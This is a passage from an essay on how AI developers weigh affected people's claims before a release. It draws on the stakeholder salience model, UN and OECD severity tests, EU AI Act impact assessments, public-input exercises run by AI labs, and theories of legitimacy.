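The sample was not random and covered many kinds of AI work, so the percentages may not hold for the few companies that train the largest models. The study was also about development, not launch. People whom a team ignored while the product was still easy to change seem unlikely to get more say once it is finished, but a launch attracts press and regulators who may speak for them.

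### What makes organisations drop a system

If consultation rarely reaches people without power, outside pressure may do more for them. *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems. It found 91 cases in which an organisation had stopped building or using an AI system, starting from a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. In 77 of these cases, the system was already in use.

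Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, legal or regulatory concerns to about 40%, and what Chappidi and Singh call stakeholder feedback to about half (they give 48 cases in one place and 45 in another). Their feedback category includes both organisations asking people what they think and people resisting uninvited, which are very different. The examples they describe from the database are mostly resistance. Users or people whose data a system held complained about it on social media, civil rights and privacy groups criticised it, and journalists investigated it.

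Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems their organisations had abandoned and 5 they thought should have been abandoned. Stakeholder feedback was a factor in 8 of these 17 cases, and technical difficulties in development in 14. The organisations often abandoned systems before launch, when outsiders would have known nothing about them.

The evidence doesn't show that protest works and consultation doesn't. The database collects public controversies, so most of its cases had attracted criticism before any abandonment. Fewer than 5% of its entries led to abandonment. Successful consultation is also hard to see, because a company that drops an idea after talking to tenants is unlikely to announce it.

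Even success may be temporary, and Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the system had come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme but years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its facial analysis and kept the rest. That may have been enough for applicants who objected only to the facial analysis, but not for those who objected to software judging them at all.

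### Guardians and what they do to a claim

A guardian uses its power to support someone else's claim, as Alaska's government and courts did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Guardians differ in which claims they can take up. A court can act only after somebody sues, as authors and artists have done over copyright. A state attorney general in the United States can often act for residents who have never complained. A regulator can investigate on its own initiative, but only within its legal authority.

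Unions have utilitarian power because their members can stop work, but they can use it only against the employers they bargain with. When the Writers Guild of America won limits on AI after its 2023 strike, the agreement bound film and television studios but did not prevent a developer from releasing a model that writes scripts. Advocacy groups mostly have normative power and need a journalist, a court or a legislator to act on their claims.

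The case of fake sexual images shows how much a guardian can change. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, bans AI systems from the market if their purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans a system if such images are a foreseeable result of its design and the developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

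This directly affects the release decision, because a developer without adequate safeguards cannot legally launch in the EU. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people report, so a report from the schoolteacher carries the same legal weight as one from the actress with ten million followers. In the salience model's terms, the teacher's claim has become definitive without her having to become famous or hire a lawyer.

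But the law covers only part of what she might object to. Her complaint may have been that strangers can put her in any scene they like, while the ban covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. If a pupil used the same generator to show her drunk in front of a class, the picture could end her career, and this ban would not apply to it, though other laws might. Legislators need boundaries that a court can enforce, and they drew this one around a harm that many people recognise.

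A guardian can misstate a claim for less respectable reasons too. Lawyers may prefer a cash settlement to a change in the product, and a politician may choose the version of a grievance that makes the best speech. An advocacy group may never have consulted the people it speaks for. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Council of Europe, advises project teams to examine whether a representative's claim to speak for a group is legitimate. It also says that a representative is sometimes necessary, because taking part themselves could put vulnerable people at risk.

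Relying on guardians may not end domination. Douglas and colleagues note that when a regulator decides how to distribute a technology's risks and benefits, both those who gain and those at risk depend on the regulator. The teacher then depends on an official instead of a company. This is usually better for her, since officials work under public rules and she can appeal or vote. It is less of an improvement when the guardian is a private group that answers mainly to its donors.

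### Panels run by the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the population, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals.

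The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to use when judging its own answers. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more. The researchers then trained one model on each version. The two were about equally capable, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, including age and disability.

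When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had used this research to add a principle about respect for disability rights.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten grants of $100,000 to outside teams for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI, and it later set up its own "collective alignment" team. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank a model's possible answers to sensitive questions. Staff compared the rankings with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

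Both exercises were about how a chatbot should answer, and neither company asked its participants whether to launch a model, when, or to whom. Leslie and colleagues distinguish four levels of engagement: informing people, consulting them on topics the team has already chosen, working with them as partners, and empowering them to make decisions. These exercises were mainly consultation. The companies chose the topics, selected the participants and decided what to do with the answers, which they were free to ignore. Leslie and colleagues warn that such engagement can become a "cosmetic" tool for legitimising a project. The disability principle suggests that Anthropic's exercise was more than cosmetic, but Anthropic still decided how much influence the participants had.

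A representative panel is also a poor way to find the people a release will hurt most. If one adult in 5,000 were a professional translator, a panel of 1,000 people would probably include none, even if the product under discussion would destroy their trade. Voting makes this worse, because a claim that is vital to a few people may get little support from everyone else. The public's support for accessibility shows that people do sometimes vote for others' interests, though disability is a cause most people already know about.

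The citizens' jury, which Leslie and colleagues describe, is a better model for a release decision. With an independent facilitator, 12 to 24 people spend two to seven days on a question, ideally a single clear one such as "Should this image generator be able to edit photographs of real people at launch?" The jury could meet while the developer was still testing the product, so lack of time is not a convincing excuse. Developers would worry more about showing an unreleased product to outsiders, although they already show such products to selected customers. A jury is too small to represent everyone, so it would still have to hear from translators and others with a particular stake. Unless the developer bound itself in advance to follow the verdict, or at least to publish its reasons for refusing, the jury would be just another consultation.

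### Duties to look for the people without influence

An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may harm and what to do about it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out one for AI, covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of a proposal by Leslie and colleagues, which told teams to list the "most and least powerful" groups and those with limited influence, and to pay special attention to engaging the groups with the least influence. A team following this advice would look for the schoolteacher before the actress, as would a team following *AI Sustainability in Practice*.

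The Council of Europe kept a milder form of this, asking teams to consider including the views of people who are disproportionately at risk, are especially vulnerable, or have "particularly limited ability to influence how the system is designed and used". But the whole method is voluntary, and a team using it may skip the engagement step. The stricter 2021 proposal called for some consultation even when a team had found no likely harm to anyone's rights. The detailed questions for judging stakeholders' salience were still unwritten when the Council published the current edition in April 2026.

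The order of the steps also matters. A team first analyses the risks, weighs the system's benefits against its harms, and makes an initial decision on whether to build or deploy it. The team normally engages stakeholders after that. Teams may change the order and revisit their conclusions later, but a team that follows the usual sequence first considers abandoning the project before it has heard from the people with most reason to want it abandoned.

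*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the Turing Institute's version for adding a severity score to a likelihood score. An extra point of likelihood then raises the total by the same amount whether the harm is a small inconvenience or a wrongful arrest. The Council of Europe's edition lets teams choose how to combine the scores, or use none, so they don't have to add them. But a developer that wants to launch can then pick the method that gives the lowest risk rating.

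Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A deployer must identify the groups its use of the system is likely to affect and the harms they may suffer, and say what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It must then notify a public authority of the results.

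The duty is not yet in effect because the 2026 amendments postponed it, along with other rules. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the listed high-risk uses. The amendments also let a deployer refer to a data protection assessment it has already done, or copy in the relevant parts, and require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify compliance. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but if a bank's earlier assessment left out a group of people, copying from it will leave them out again.

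In the assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a deployer must list the people it may harm but need not speak to any of them, though the Act's preamble suggests doing so where appropriate. A private company that sorts CVs with AI usually falls outside this duty, so the duty doesn't protect its job applicants. Because the duty falls on deployers, a developer can release a model without making an assessment.

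Still, a legal duty might change behaviour where guidance has not. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 28% of respondents said they involved stakeholders partly to meet legal requirements, and those respondents ranked it as their second most important reason. A binding rule to consult affected non-users would give companies a motive they already act on. Article 27 could also affect developers indirectly, because deployers are their customers. A bank that finds a scoring model likely to treat some borrowers unfairly can refuse to buy it until the developer fixes the problem, so the bank's power as a customer serves the borrowers' interests.

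## Urgency compared with severity of harm

A bank that tests a scoring model before buying it can protect borrowers who have never heard of it. Under the salience model, those borrowers' claim would probably not count as urgent, because urgency depends on how claimants see their own situation. People can feel great urgency about a small loss and none about a grave harm.

### Time sensitivity and criticality

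Mitchell and colleagues considered a claim urgent when it is both time-sensitive (the claimant finds delay unacceptable) and critical (the matter is important to the claimant). They gave several reasons a claim might be critical. A stakeholder, such as a start-up that has built its whole product on one developer's model, may own assets that would lose value in any other use. It may also have a sentimental attachment, expect the firm to go on supplying something valuable, or attach importance to something the firm puts at risk.

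Both conditions for urgency refer to the claimant's own view, with good reason. A manager who has never needed a screen reader may think an unlabelled button trivial, even when a blind customer can't do her job until somebody fixes it. Asking her how much it matters corrects that mistake. But this only works if claimants know enough to have a view.

### The neighbours of the nuclear plant

Mitchell and colleagues gave an example of this difficulty. The neighbours of a nuclear plant that is about to melt down have a serious claim on the plant, but they may not know how little time they have or how much is at stake, so they may not act on it.

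Suppose a reactor's cooling fails at night, and the engineers know the core is overheating while the families nearby are asleep. The families don't find delay unacceptable, because they don't know about the failure. Read literally, the definition gives their claim no urgency when they have most to lose.

The 1997 paper treats urgency as a perception, which the stakeholder, the managers or others may get right or wrong. The engineers could therefore see urgency in the families' claim before the families do. But people can be wrong about urgency only if there is some fact about it, and that fact can't be what the families currently find unacceptable. The obvious fix is to ask what the families would find unacceptable if they knew what the engineers know, and by that standard their claim is as urgent as a claim can be.

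The families also have the advantage that everybody recognises a nuclear plant's neighbours as having a proper claim on it. In the United States, emergency planners prepare to evacuate people within about ten miles of a plant. Nobody can use distance in this way to identify the people affected by a model that screens job applications. An applicant whom it will assess next spring hasn't heard of it, and no manager has thought of her, so she is a non-stakeholder in the salience model, though she is a stakeholder under Freeman's definition.

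### Statistical victims before a launch

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money for an operation to keep a particular six-year-old girl alive until Christmas, but few of them will be upset to hear that slightly more patients will die because hospitals are short of tax revenue. The patients are statistical victims rather than identified ones like the girl, because nobody knows which of them will die.

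Some of the people an AI system harms are identifiable before its release, such as illustrators whose pictures the developer used in training. But most people the product will harm are still statistical victims on launch day. The developer of an image generator may know from earlier products that some users will make fake sexual pictures of people they know. If one of those pictures will be of a schoolteacher, neither she nor the developer knows it yet, so she has no reason to write to the company and no injury to sue over.

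Asking what people would want if they were informed helps the families near the plant more than it helps the teacher. Each family is in serious danger. The teacher would learn only that her chance of appearing in such a picture was very small, perhaps smaller than other risks she accepts every day, and she could reasonably decide that the matter wasn't critical to her. If everyone else reasoned the same way, nobody would have an urgent claim, even though the developer could be almost certain that the launch would seriously harm someone. That harm is apparent only when the small risks are added up across a large population.

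Once the teacher finds the pictures, she has an urgent claim that nearly everyone would recognise. The developer can block the user who made them and add a filter that protects other people, but it can no longer prevent the harm to her. If it waits for urgent claims before acting, it will learn about each kind of harm from people who have already suffered it.

Psychologists disagree about how much more people care about identified victims than statistical ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that donors gave about twice as much to help one named girl as they did after reading statistics about hunger. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found no such effect. Even if executives cared equally about both, statistical victims still couldn't press a claim in a release decision.

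### Urgent claims about small losses

The opposite mistake is to prioritize a loud claim about a loss that is minor or easy to reverse. Suppose an advertising agency is using the same image generator for a swimwear campaign due on Friday, and the filter keeps blocking its requests. The agency wants the developer to loosen the filter by Thursday. Its claim is urgent because delay is unacceptable to the agency and the campaign contract is important to it. If the agency is also a large customer whose contract with the developer promises technical support, it is a definitive stakeholder.

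The agency stands to lose a fee, which the developer could refund, or a few days spent hiring a photographer. A looser filter might also let through more sexual pictures of real people, but the people who would appear in them don't know about the request, so the executives would hear only from the agency. A small agency that would go bankrupt without the contract has a more serious claim, but the developer can't tell from the deadline alone whether that is so.

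### The United Nations' severity test

Another way to rank claims is to start from the harm. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (United Nations, 2011). John Ruggie, a professor the UN had appointed to study the subject, developed the 31 principles over six years. They aren't legally binding, but under them companies of any size should avoid infringing human rights and should address the harms they have a part in.

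Under Principle 24, a company that has to choose which harms to address first should start by preventing and mitigating those "that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". According to the commentary on Principle 14, severity depends on a harm's "scale, scope and irremediable character".

*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), a guide to the principles, defines the three terms. Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects or will affect. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least as good as their earlier one. Compensation counts as a remedy only to the extent that money can do this. Any one of the three is enough to make a harm severe, so a grave harm to a single person can qualify. The guide also gives an example of how delay makes a harm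 worse. Workers whom a company has unfairly dismissed may have to move away to find other jobs, which makes it harder to reinstate them.

This test separates the agency from the teacher regardless of who has complained. The agency's loss is modest, affects few people, and can be repaired with money. The teacher could lose her job and her peace of mind because of the fake pictures, other people will suffer the same harm, and compensation will not delete the copies on strangers' phones.

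The guide calls the rights most at risk from a company's activities its "salient" human rights. The word means something different in the 1997 paper, since a right could be highly salient in the UN's sense and still get no priority from managers.

The Guiding Principles also suit the period before release better than urgency does. Companies should assess their effects on human rights before major decisions, such as a product launch, which is one of the commentary's examples. The assessment should cover potential harms, which companies should prevent or mitigate, and actual harms, which they should remedy. Companies should consult the people they may affect directly. If that isn't possible, they should consider alternatives such as asking independent experts, including human rights defenders. Because a developer can't consult statistical victims, it could consult a charity that supports women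 depicted in fake sexual pictures that strangers made with earlier products.

### Putting harms in order

Backer (2026), in a draft commentary on the Guiding Principles, describes a tension between ranking harms to human rights and the belief that all human rights are universal and indivisible. If no right is more important than another, it may seem wrong for a company to put one before the rest. The United Nations guide accepts that human rights law contains no hierarchy. In the guide, the ranking sets the order in which a company addresses harms, starting with the most severe, and the company remains responsible for all of them.

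Dealing with some harms before others, as Principle 24 describes, is reasonable for a clothing company that has found problems at forty factories and has inspectors for ten. The case for it is weaker for an AI release, because people may suffer the harms that the developer leaves for later. Principle 24 also applies only where a company has to prioritise, and a developer usually chooses its own launch date. If it could fix two dangerous faults by waiting another month, it can't claim that it had time for only one.

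Ordinary risk management considers both the probability and the severity of a harm. Under the UN guide, severity must dominate, and a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe harm lower priority. Without this rule, managers who want to launch could nearly always justify lowering a harm's priority by describing it as unlikely. Whether anyone could remedy the harm afterwards is also a key consideration.

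A developer has to consider how likely a harm is as well as how severe it would be. A recipe assistant could suggest a dish containing nuts to someone with a fatal allergy, and a persistent critic could describe how almost any feature of a general-purpose chatbot might lead to a death. If the developer gave all of these possibilities the highest priority, it would have no way to rank them. Claims of catastrophic risk raise the same difficulty with much more at stake.

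A developer also has to decide whether to estimate the chance of harm to a particular person or to anyone in a group. The image generator may be almost certain to harm some teacher, even though the chance that it will harm this particular teacher is tiny. The chance of harm to any teacher should inform the decision to launch, so an executive who quotes the chance for one teacher to show that harm is unlikely has made a mistake.

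### Severity in guidance on AI

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that the project's taxonomy of risks from generative AI examines ten human rights that the technology may harm. *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives two reasons for starting from rights. Rights direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, and they provide agreed standards for assessing those harms. A team that works through a list of rights can find the job applicant even if she doesn't complain, but it needs more than the list to decide which harm to address first.

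BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, a guide for practitioners, recommends assessing an AI product against all internationally recognised human rights and then prioritising the risks by severity, with emphasis on vulnerable and marginalised groups.

The most detailed of these documents is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), an association of mostly wealthy countries. The guidance is voluntary and is written for companies that supply, build or use AI systems. The OECD published it on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance uses the UN's three factors, adds likelihood, and gives examples of each.

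| Factor | What a company assesses | Examples from the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave the harm is | Software that determines the length of criminal sentences; explicit images made to harass and blackmail someone |
| Scope | How far the harm reaches | Data centres that use too much water where supplies are at risk; biased software that leads a government to cancel aid to thousands of families |
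| Irremediability | How far anyone can undo the harm | A chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is | Many reports of people misusing similar systems; a fifth of a chatbot's users reporting violent content |

The schoolteacher and the family beside the data centre are both examples of the people described here. Reports of people misusing similar systems are especially useful before a launch because they are evidence about statistical victims. If competitors' image generators have produced fake sexual pictures, a developer can't reasonably say it must wait for complaints about its own generator.

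The OECD gives likelihood a larger role than the UN does, defining a harm's significance as a function of both likelihood and severity. If a system has one improbable but very severe risk and another that is very probable but less severe, it says the developer should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever the developer considers more significant at the time. This is more workable than ignoring probability, but it leaves the hardest comparison to the developer's judgement and weakens the UN's protection against managers who call a severe harm unlikely.

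Under the guidance, a company should stop developing and deploying a system when severe harm is already happening or significant harm is imminent, until it can manage the risks sufficiently. The bar for bringing back a suspended model should be high if the model has been shown to be capable of causing harm. For less extreme cases, the OECD suggests releasing a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges. A gradual release usually harms fewer people before the developer notices a problem, though those people still become identified victims.

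### Whether severity should replace urgency

Demanding stakeholders, who have only urgency, are the clearest reason to agree with Neville, Bell and Whitwell that urgency has no place in identifying stakeholders. If someone has no proper claim on a firm and can't affect it, wanting an answer by Friday gives the firm no reason to treat them as a stakeholder. A lack of urgency doesn't rule someone out either, because the job applicant has an interest in a fair assessment even if she isn't worried about it yet.

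The argument is about who counts as a stakeholder, so urgency can still help rank stakeholders' claims. A developer that has obligations to both the teacher and the agency still has to decide which to answer first.

The model could keep urgency and add severity as a separate attribute, much as some writers on AI have added harm. This would help the teacher but do little for statistical victims if managers went on counting attributes. The applicant would have one attribute, the severity of what may happen to her, while the thieves with the stolen source code would still have two. Under Proposition 1, she would move from no salience to low salience.

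It seems better to decide whose interests should shape a release by the severity of the harm than by the urgency of the claim. Time still matters as a fact about the harm, and it should affect how soon a company acts. Under Principle 24, a company should act early where delay would make a harm irremediable, whether or not the victims have noticed it. A fake picture can spread in hours, so a report of one needs an answer the same day. An illustrator's loss of commissions may be just as serious for her, but a week's delay in replying will probably make less difference.

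Criticality is still useful as evidence of scale. Probably nobody in the developer's office knows how a fake sexual picture affects a teacher who has to face thirty pupils the next morning. When she says the matter is critical to her, the company learns something about the gravity of the harm that it couldn't have worked out alone. Her silence before the launch gives it no information about how grave the harm would be.

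Managers will still need to track other people's deadlines, including those set by courts and agencies. But a deadline can be worth meeting without giving the person who set it more influence over the launch.

### Who does the scoring

The main objection to ranking harms by severity is that someone, usually an employee of the developer, still has to decide how severe each harm is. A severity score could therefore leave the affected public dependent on what managers perceive, as the salience model did, and people may also mistake the score for a measurement.

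Neither the UN nor the OECD gives a formula for combining scale, scope and irremediability. The UN commentary describes severity as relative to the other harms a company has identified. A developer that has overlooked the worst harm can therefore rank the rest correctly and still address the wrong harm first. A team whose bonuses depend on a spring launch also has a motive to describe a grave harm as moderate.

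The OECD did not decide in advance which risks matter most, so that its guidance wouldn't go out of date, and expects each company to identify its own priorities. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, said it was disappointed that the final text fails to identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The complaint is a little too strong, because the guidance does list uses classed as high-risk in other frameworks, such as sorting CVs and scoring credit, alongside the examples in its table. But a company may decide that an example doesn't apply to it, and OECD Watch is right that this leaves much to the company's own judgement.

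Consultation is the natural check, and the OECD recommends it throughout, especially with the people most vulnerable to harm. But it concedes that a very large company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to consult people about each one, and that consultation on individual products may be practical only in certain high-risk contexts. The company then has to judge whether a product is high-risk before hearing from the people who could tell it that. If staff give the image generator a low score in the first questionnaire, the company may never ask a teacher about it.

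Still, a severity score has one advantage over a manager's sense of salience because outsiders can show that the score is wrong. If a developer has recorded that victims can easily remedy the harm from a fake picture, a lawyer who has spent two years trying to get such pictures removed can dispute that with the correspondence. An executive who says only that the issue did not seem pressing is much harder to refute.

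That advantage depends on outsiders seeing the scores. The OECD recommends that companies publish their criteria and explain their priorities, and the Guiding Principles call for human rights expertise from inside the company, from independent outsiders, or both. For a release that could cause severe harm, inside expertise alone seems too weak. People whose pay doesn't depend on the launch should score the harms, after speaking to victims of similar products. The developer should publish the scores early enough for someone to challenge them before the release.

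## What makes a claim legitimate, and who decides

A developer that adds free transcription to its chatbot may bankrupt a small company that sells transcription. The owner's loss could be severe, especially if she put her savings into the business. But most people would say she has no right to stop the launch, because any business can lose customers to a better product. The schoolteacher in the fake pictures might suffer no more than the owner, yet she seems entitled to have the developer prevent the harm. The UN's severity test doesn't explain this difference, because it ranks harms to human rights, and anyone who uses it has already decided which harms give people a proper claim. In the salience model, that decision is a question of legitimacy.

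### Actions, relationships and claims

Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defines legitimacy as a shared perception that an entity's actions are proper. Suchman was explaining how organisations win public acceptance, and organisations such as hospitals and banks constantly do things that people can judge as proper or improper.

Mitchell and colleagues kept the wording but applied it to other things. Early in their paper, they apply it to a stakeholder's relationship with the firm. Later they apply it to either the stakeholder's standing in society or its claim on the firm. These can differ, since a bank with excellent standing can make an outrageous claim. The definition is also hard to apply when a stakeholder has done very little. When a screening model rejects a prospective tenant, all she has done is apply for a flat. People generally consider that proper, but their approval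 doesn't settle whether the model's developer owes her an explanation.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that the definition is imprecise and hard to put into practice. They valued it partly because it treats legitimacy as more than a party's opinion of itself. They noted that individuals, organisations and whole societies may define legitimacy differently, but they didn't say whose norms prevail in a conflict. For example, landlords may see automatic screening as ordinary business while tenants find it insulting. Because the model predicts what managers do, the norms that matter in practice are probably the ones managers share.

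The 1997 paper adds that claimants and managers may misjudge whether a claim is legitimate. Under Suchman's definition, they can only be misjudging what other people think. A society can't be wrong about a claim's legitimacy, because its shared perception is what makes the claim legitimate. Anyone who believes a society can be wrong about who deserves a hearing needs another definition.

### Claimant, claim and behaviour

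*Three Elements Of Stakeholder Legitimacy* (Santana, 2012) separates the legitimacy of the stakeholder as an entity from the legitimacy of its claim and of its behaviour. An AI company could easily face a case where only the claim is legitimate. For example, a hacker might break into the developer's servers, discover that the filter against fake sexual pictures fails when users write in Portuguese, and threaten to publish staff emails unless the company repairs it. His claim is legitimate because the developer should already have fixed the filter, even though he has no standing and his behaviour is criminal.

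A respected children's charity might write a courteous letter asking the developer to stop its chatbot from mentioning a newspaper's investigation into the charity's accounts. The request would be improper, even though neither the charity nor the letter is objectionable.

If managers have to give each party a single rating for legitimacy, they will probably reject the hacker's demand and take the charity's too seriously. Judging the claim separately from the claimant lets the developer repair the filter and call the police. The developer can also refuse the charity's demand without suggesting that the charity is disreputable.

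Eesley and Lenox, who had already proposed judging claims and claimants separately, expected the two judgements to affect each other. Khurram and colleagues quote an example from climate politics, in which the oil and coal industries express scepticism about the greenhouse effect. People have reason to discount what a party says when it profits from being believed, but they should discount it less if they can check the facts themselves. A rival developer that asks a regulator to delay a launch has an obvious motive, but that motive matters much less if the developer supplies a test that anyone can repeat.

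Santana assumed that managers construct all three kinds of legitimacy and perceive each as a matter of degree, so the framework describes their judgements in more detail without making them more reliable. But it does let managers recognise that a claim can be legitimate before anyone presses it. They can already ask whether someone in the future job applicant's position would be entitled to a fair assessment.

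### Perceived, legal and moral legitimacy

A claim has perceived legitimacy if people generally regard it as proper, and legal legitimacy if the law supports it. It has moral legitimacy if there is good moral reason to honour it, whatever managers, courts or the public think. In *Should all Stakeholders be Treated Fairly?*, Ng counts legal and moral claims as sources of legitimacy. These can conflict with each other and with public opinion.

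A defendant whose sentence depends partly on a computer's prediction that he will offend again may want to see how the software reached its score and correct any errors. Many people have little sympathy for criminal defendants, so his claim may have weak perceived legitimacy. Its legal legitimacy depends on where he lives. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider such scores, with warnings, even though the software's maker kept its method secret. His moral claim is strong whether or not the law recognizes it, because a score he cannot check could add years to his sentence.

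The law can also change while the moral claim stays the same. The schoolteacher's moral claim was as good on 1 December 2026 as it was the next day, when the European Union's ban on systems that make such pictures took effect. Conversely, a customer with a contractual right to early access may insist on it after the developer finds a dangerous fault. The customer's legal claim is still sound, but the developer may have better moral reason to pay damages than to hand over the model.

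Suchman described three kinds of legitimacy. An audience grants pragmatic legitimacy to an organisation that serves its interests, moral legitimacy to one it judges to be doing right, and cognitive legitimacy to one it takes for granted. Neville, Bell and Whitwell, who wanted to drop urgency from the salience model, kept only the moral kind and applied it mainly to the stakeholder's claim.

Khurram and colleagues objected to pragmatic legitimacy because they found it hard to distinguish from power. A firm grants pragmatic legitimacy to parties that provide something useful, and those parties can usually withhold it too. They excluded cognitive legitimacy because it concerns how much thought goes into a judgement, which reveals little about the grounds for it.

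Pragmatic legitimacy is open to objection because it allows a kind of double counting. A cloud company has power over a developer if it can cut off the developer's access to computers. If managers also call the company legitimate because they need those computers, the same computers give it two attributes. The tenant, who supplies the developer with nothing, gets neither. Limiting legitimacy to the moral kind removes this advantage, though the cloud company still has its power.

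Moral legitimacy in Suchman's sense is an audience's judgement. If the audience is a group of prejudiced managers, they can dismiss a tenant's claim as illegitimate without misapplying the concept. In a stricter sense, a claim is legitimate if there is good moral reason to honour it, so everyone could be mistaken about its legitimacy. Researchers can't measure this kind of legitimacy with a survey, which may be why many of them prefer to study perceptions. Khurram and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it was still unclear how the salience model should treat legitimacy.

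### Obligations to some and the power of others

In *Stakeholder Legitimacy*, Phillips (2003) explained legitimacy in terms of what an organisation owes people. A stakeholder has normative legitimacy if the organisation has a direct moral obligation to it. A party that can help or harm the organisation has derivative legitimacy, because managers must consider it to meet their obligations to others.

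The thieves with the source code would have derivative legitimacy, since the developer has to watch them for the schoolteacher's sake. But few people would call thieves "legitimate" in any sense, so it seems more accurate to say that managers have a legitimate reason to watch them.

The distinction only works if managers know to whom they have direct obligations. Phillips relied on a principle of fairness, which his book *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* sets out at length. The principle, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, is that those who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe something to the people whose contributions make it work. Employees and suppliers qualify easily. An illustrator whose pictures helped to train an image generator may qualify too, though she could object that nobody asked for her consent.

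The tenant and the family beside the data centre contribute nothing to the scheme, so fairness creates no obligation to them. They still have the ordinary moral claims everyone has, such as a claim not to be injured. Phillips holds that stakeholders have further claims. But in a release decision the ordinary claims may matter most, because many of the people a system harms have never dealt with its developer.

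Phillips meant the distinction between normative and derivative legitimacy to work with other accounts of what firms owe people, not only with the fairness principle. A developer could therefore keep the distinction and treat not wronging strangers as a direct obligation. The tenant would then have normative legitimacy, and a newspaper that could embarrass the developer on her behalf would have derivative legitimacy.

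### Harms too new for settled norms

A woman uses a chatbot service to build an imitation of her former partner from ten years of their private messages. He finds out and wants the service to forbid such imitations. She received the messages and may keep them, but he never agreed to let an imitation of him keep talking to her. Reasonable people could disagree about whether his complaint is legitimate, and most have probably never thought about it.

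Under Suchman's definition, legitimacy depends on an existing system of norms. If society has no settled norm about imitating a former partner, the man's claim lacks perceived legitimacy, just as it would if society had considered the question and decided against him. The salience model would class him as a demanding stakeholder in both cases, even though the lack of a settled norm is a reason to look into his complaint and a considered rejection might be a reason to dismiss it.

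Abigail Roberson's moral claim to control the use of her portrait was just as good before the law protected such claims as it was afterwards. Around 1900 a flour company in New York State printed about 25,000 advertising posters bearing the young woman's portrait without her consent. She sued, and in 1902 the state's highest court ruled four to three that the law recognised no right to privacy of the kind she claimed. The decision caused an outcry, and the next year the legislature banned the use of people's portraits in advertising without their written consent.

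People have also objected to technologies that nearly everyone later accepted, so a developer can't assume that future opinion will support whoever is complaining now. But later acceptance wouldn't prove that the complaint was bad. People may get used to a practice because they can no longer avoid it. A developer that launches a product quickly and widely can therefore influence the norms by which people later judge complaints about the product. For example, imitations of former partners might seem normal after five years because millions of people had made them.

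The man's reasons are a better guide to whether his claim is legitimate than current opinion is. If he says the imitation reveals his medical history to strangers, the service can compare his complaint with settled rules about confidential information. His claim is probably weaker if he only dislikes the idea that she still talks to him, because the service has less to compare it with.

### The developer as judge in its own cause

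Mitchell and colleagues made managers the judges of salience, drawing partly on Hill and Jones (1992), who described managers as the only stakeholder group with direct control over the firm's decisions. Managers therefore judge other people's claims while having claims of their own. An AI developer's executives often hold shares in the company whose launch they are assessing, whereas a court would not let a judge who owned shares in a company hear a case against it.

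Bias can do more damage in a judgement of legitimacy than in a severity score. A victim can use evidence to dispute a score that rates a grave harm as moderate, but an executive who decides that she has no proper claim may never investigate the harm. For example, the developer might tell a tenant that her quarrel is with her landlord, and then never find out whether the model had confused her with someone else.

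Someone in the company has to make the first judgement about whether a claim is legitimate, since courts can't rule on every complaint before a launch, but someone outside the company should be able to overturn it. Miller (2022), in *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects*, treats the people who build AI systems as moral agents who must answer for their conduct. The model uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which an actor has to explain itself to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences.

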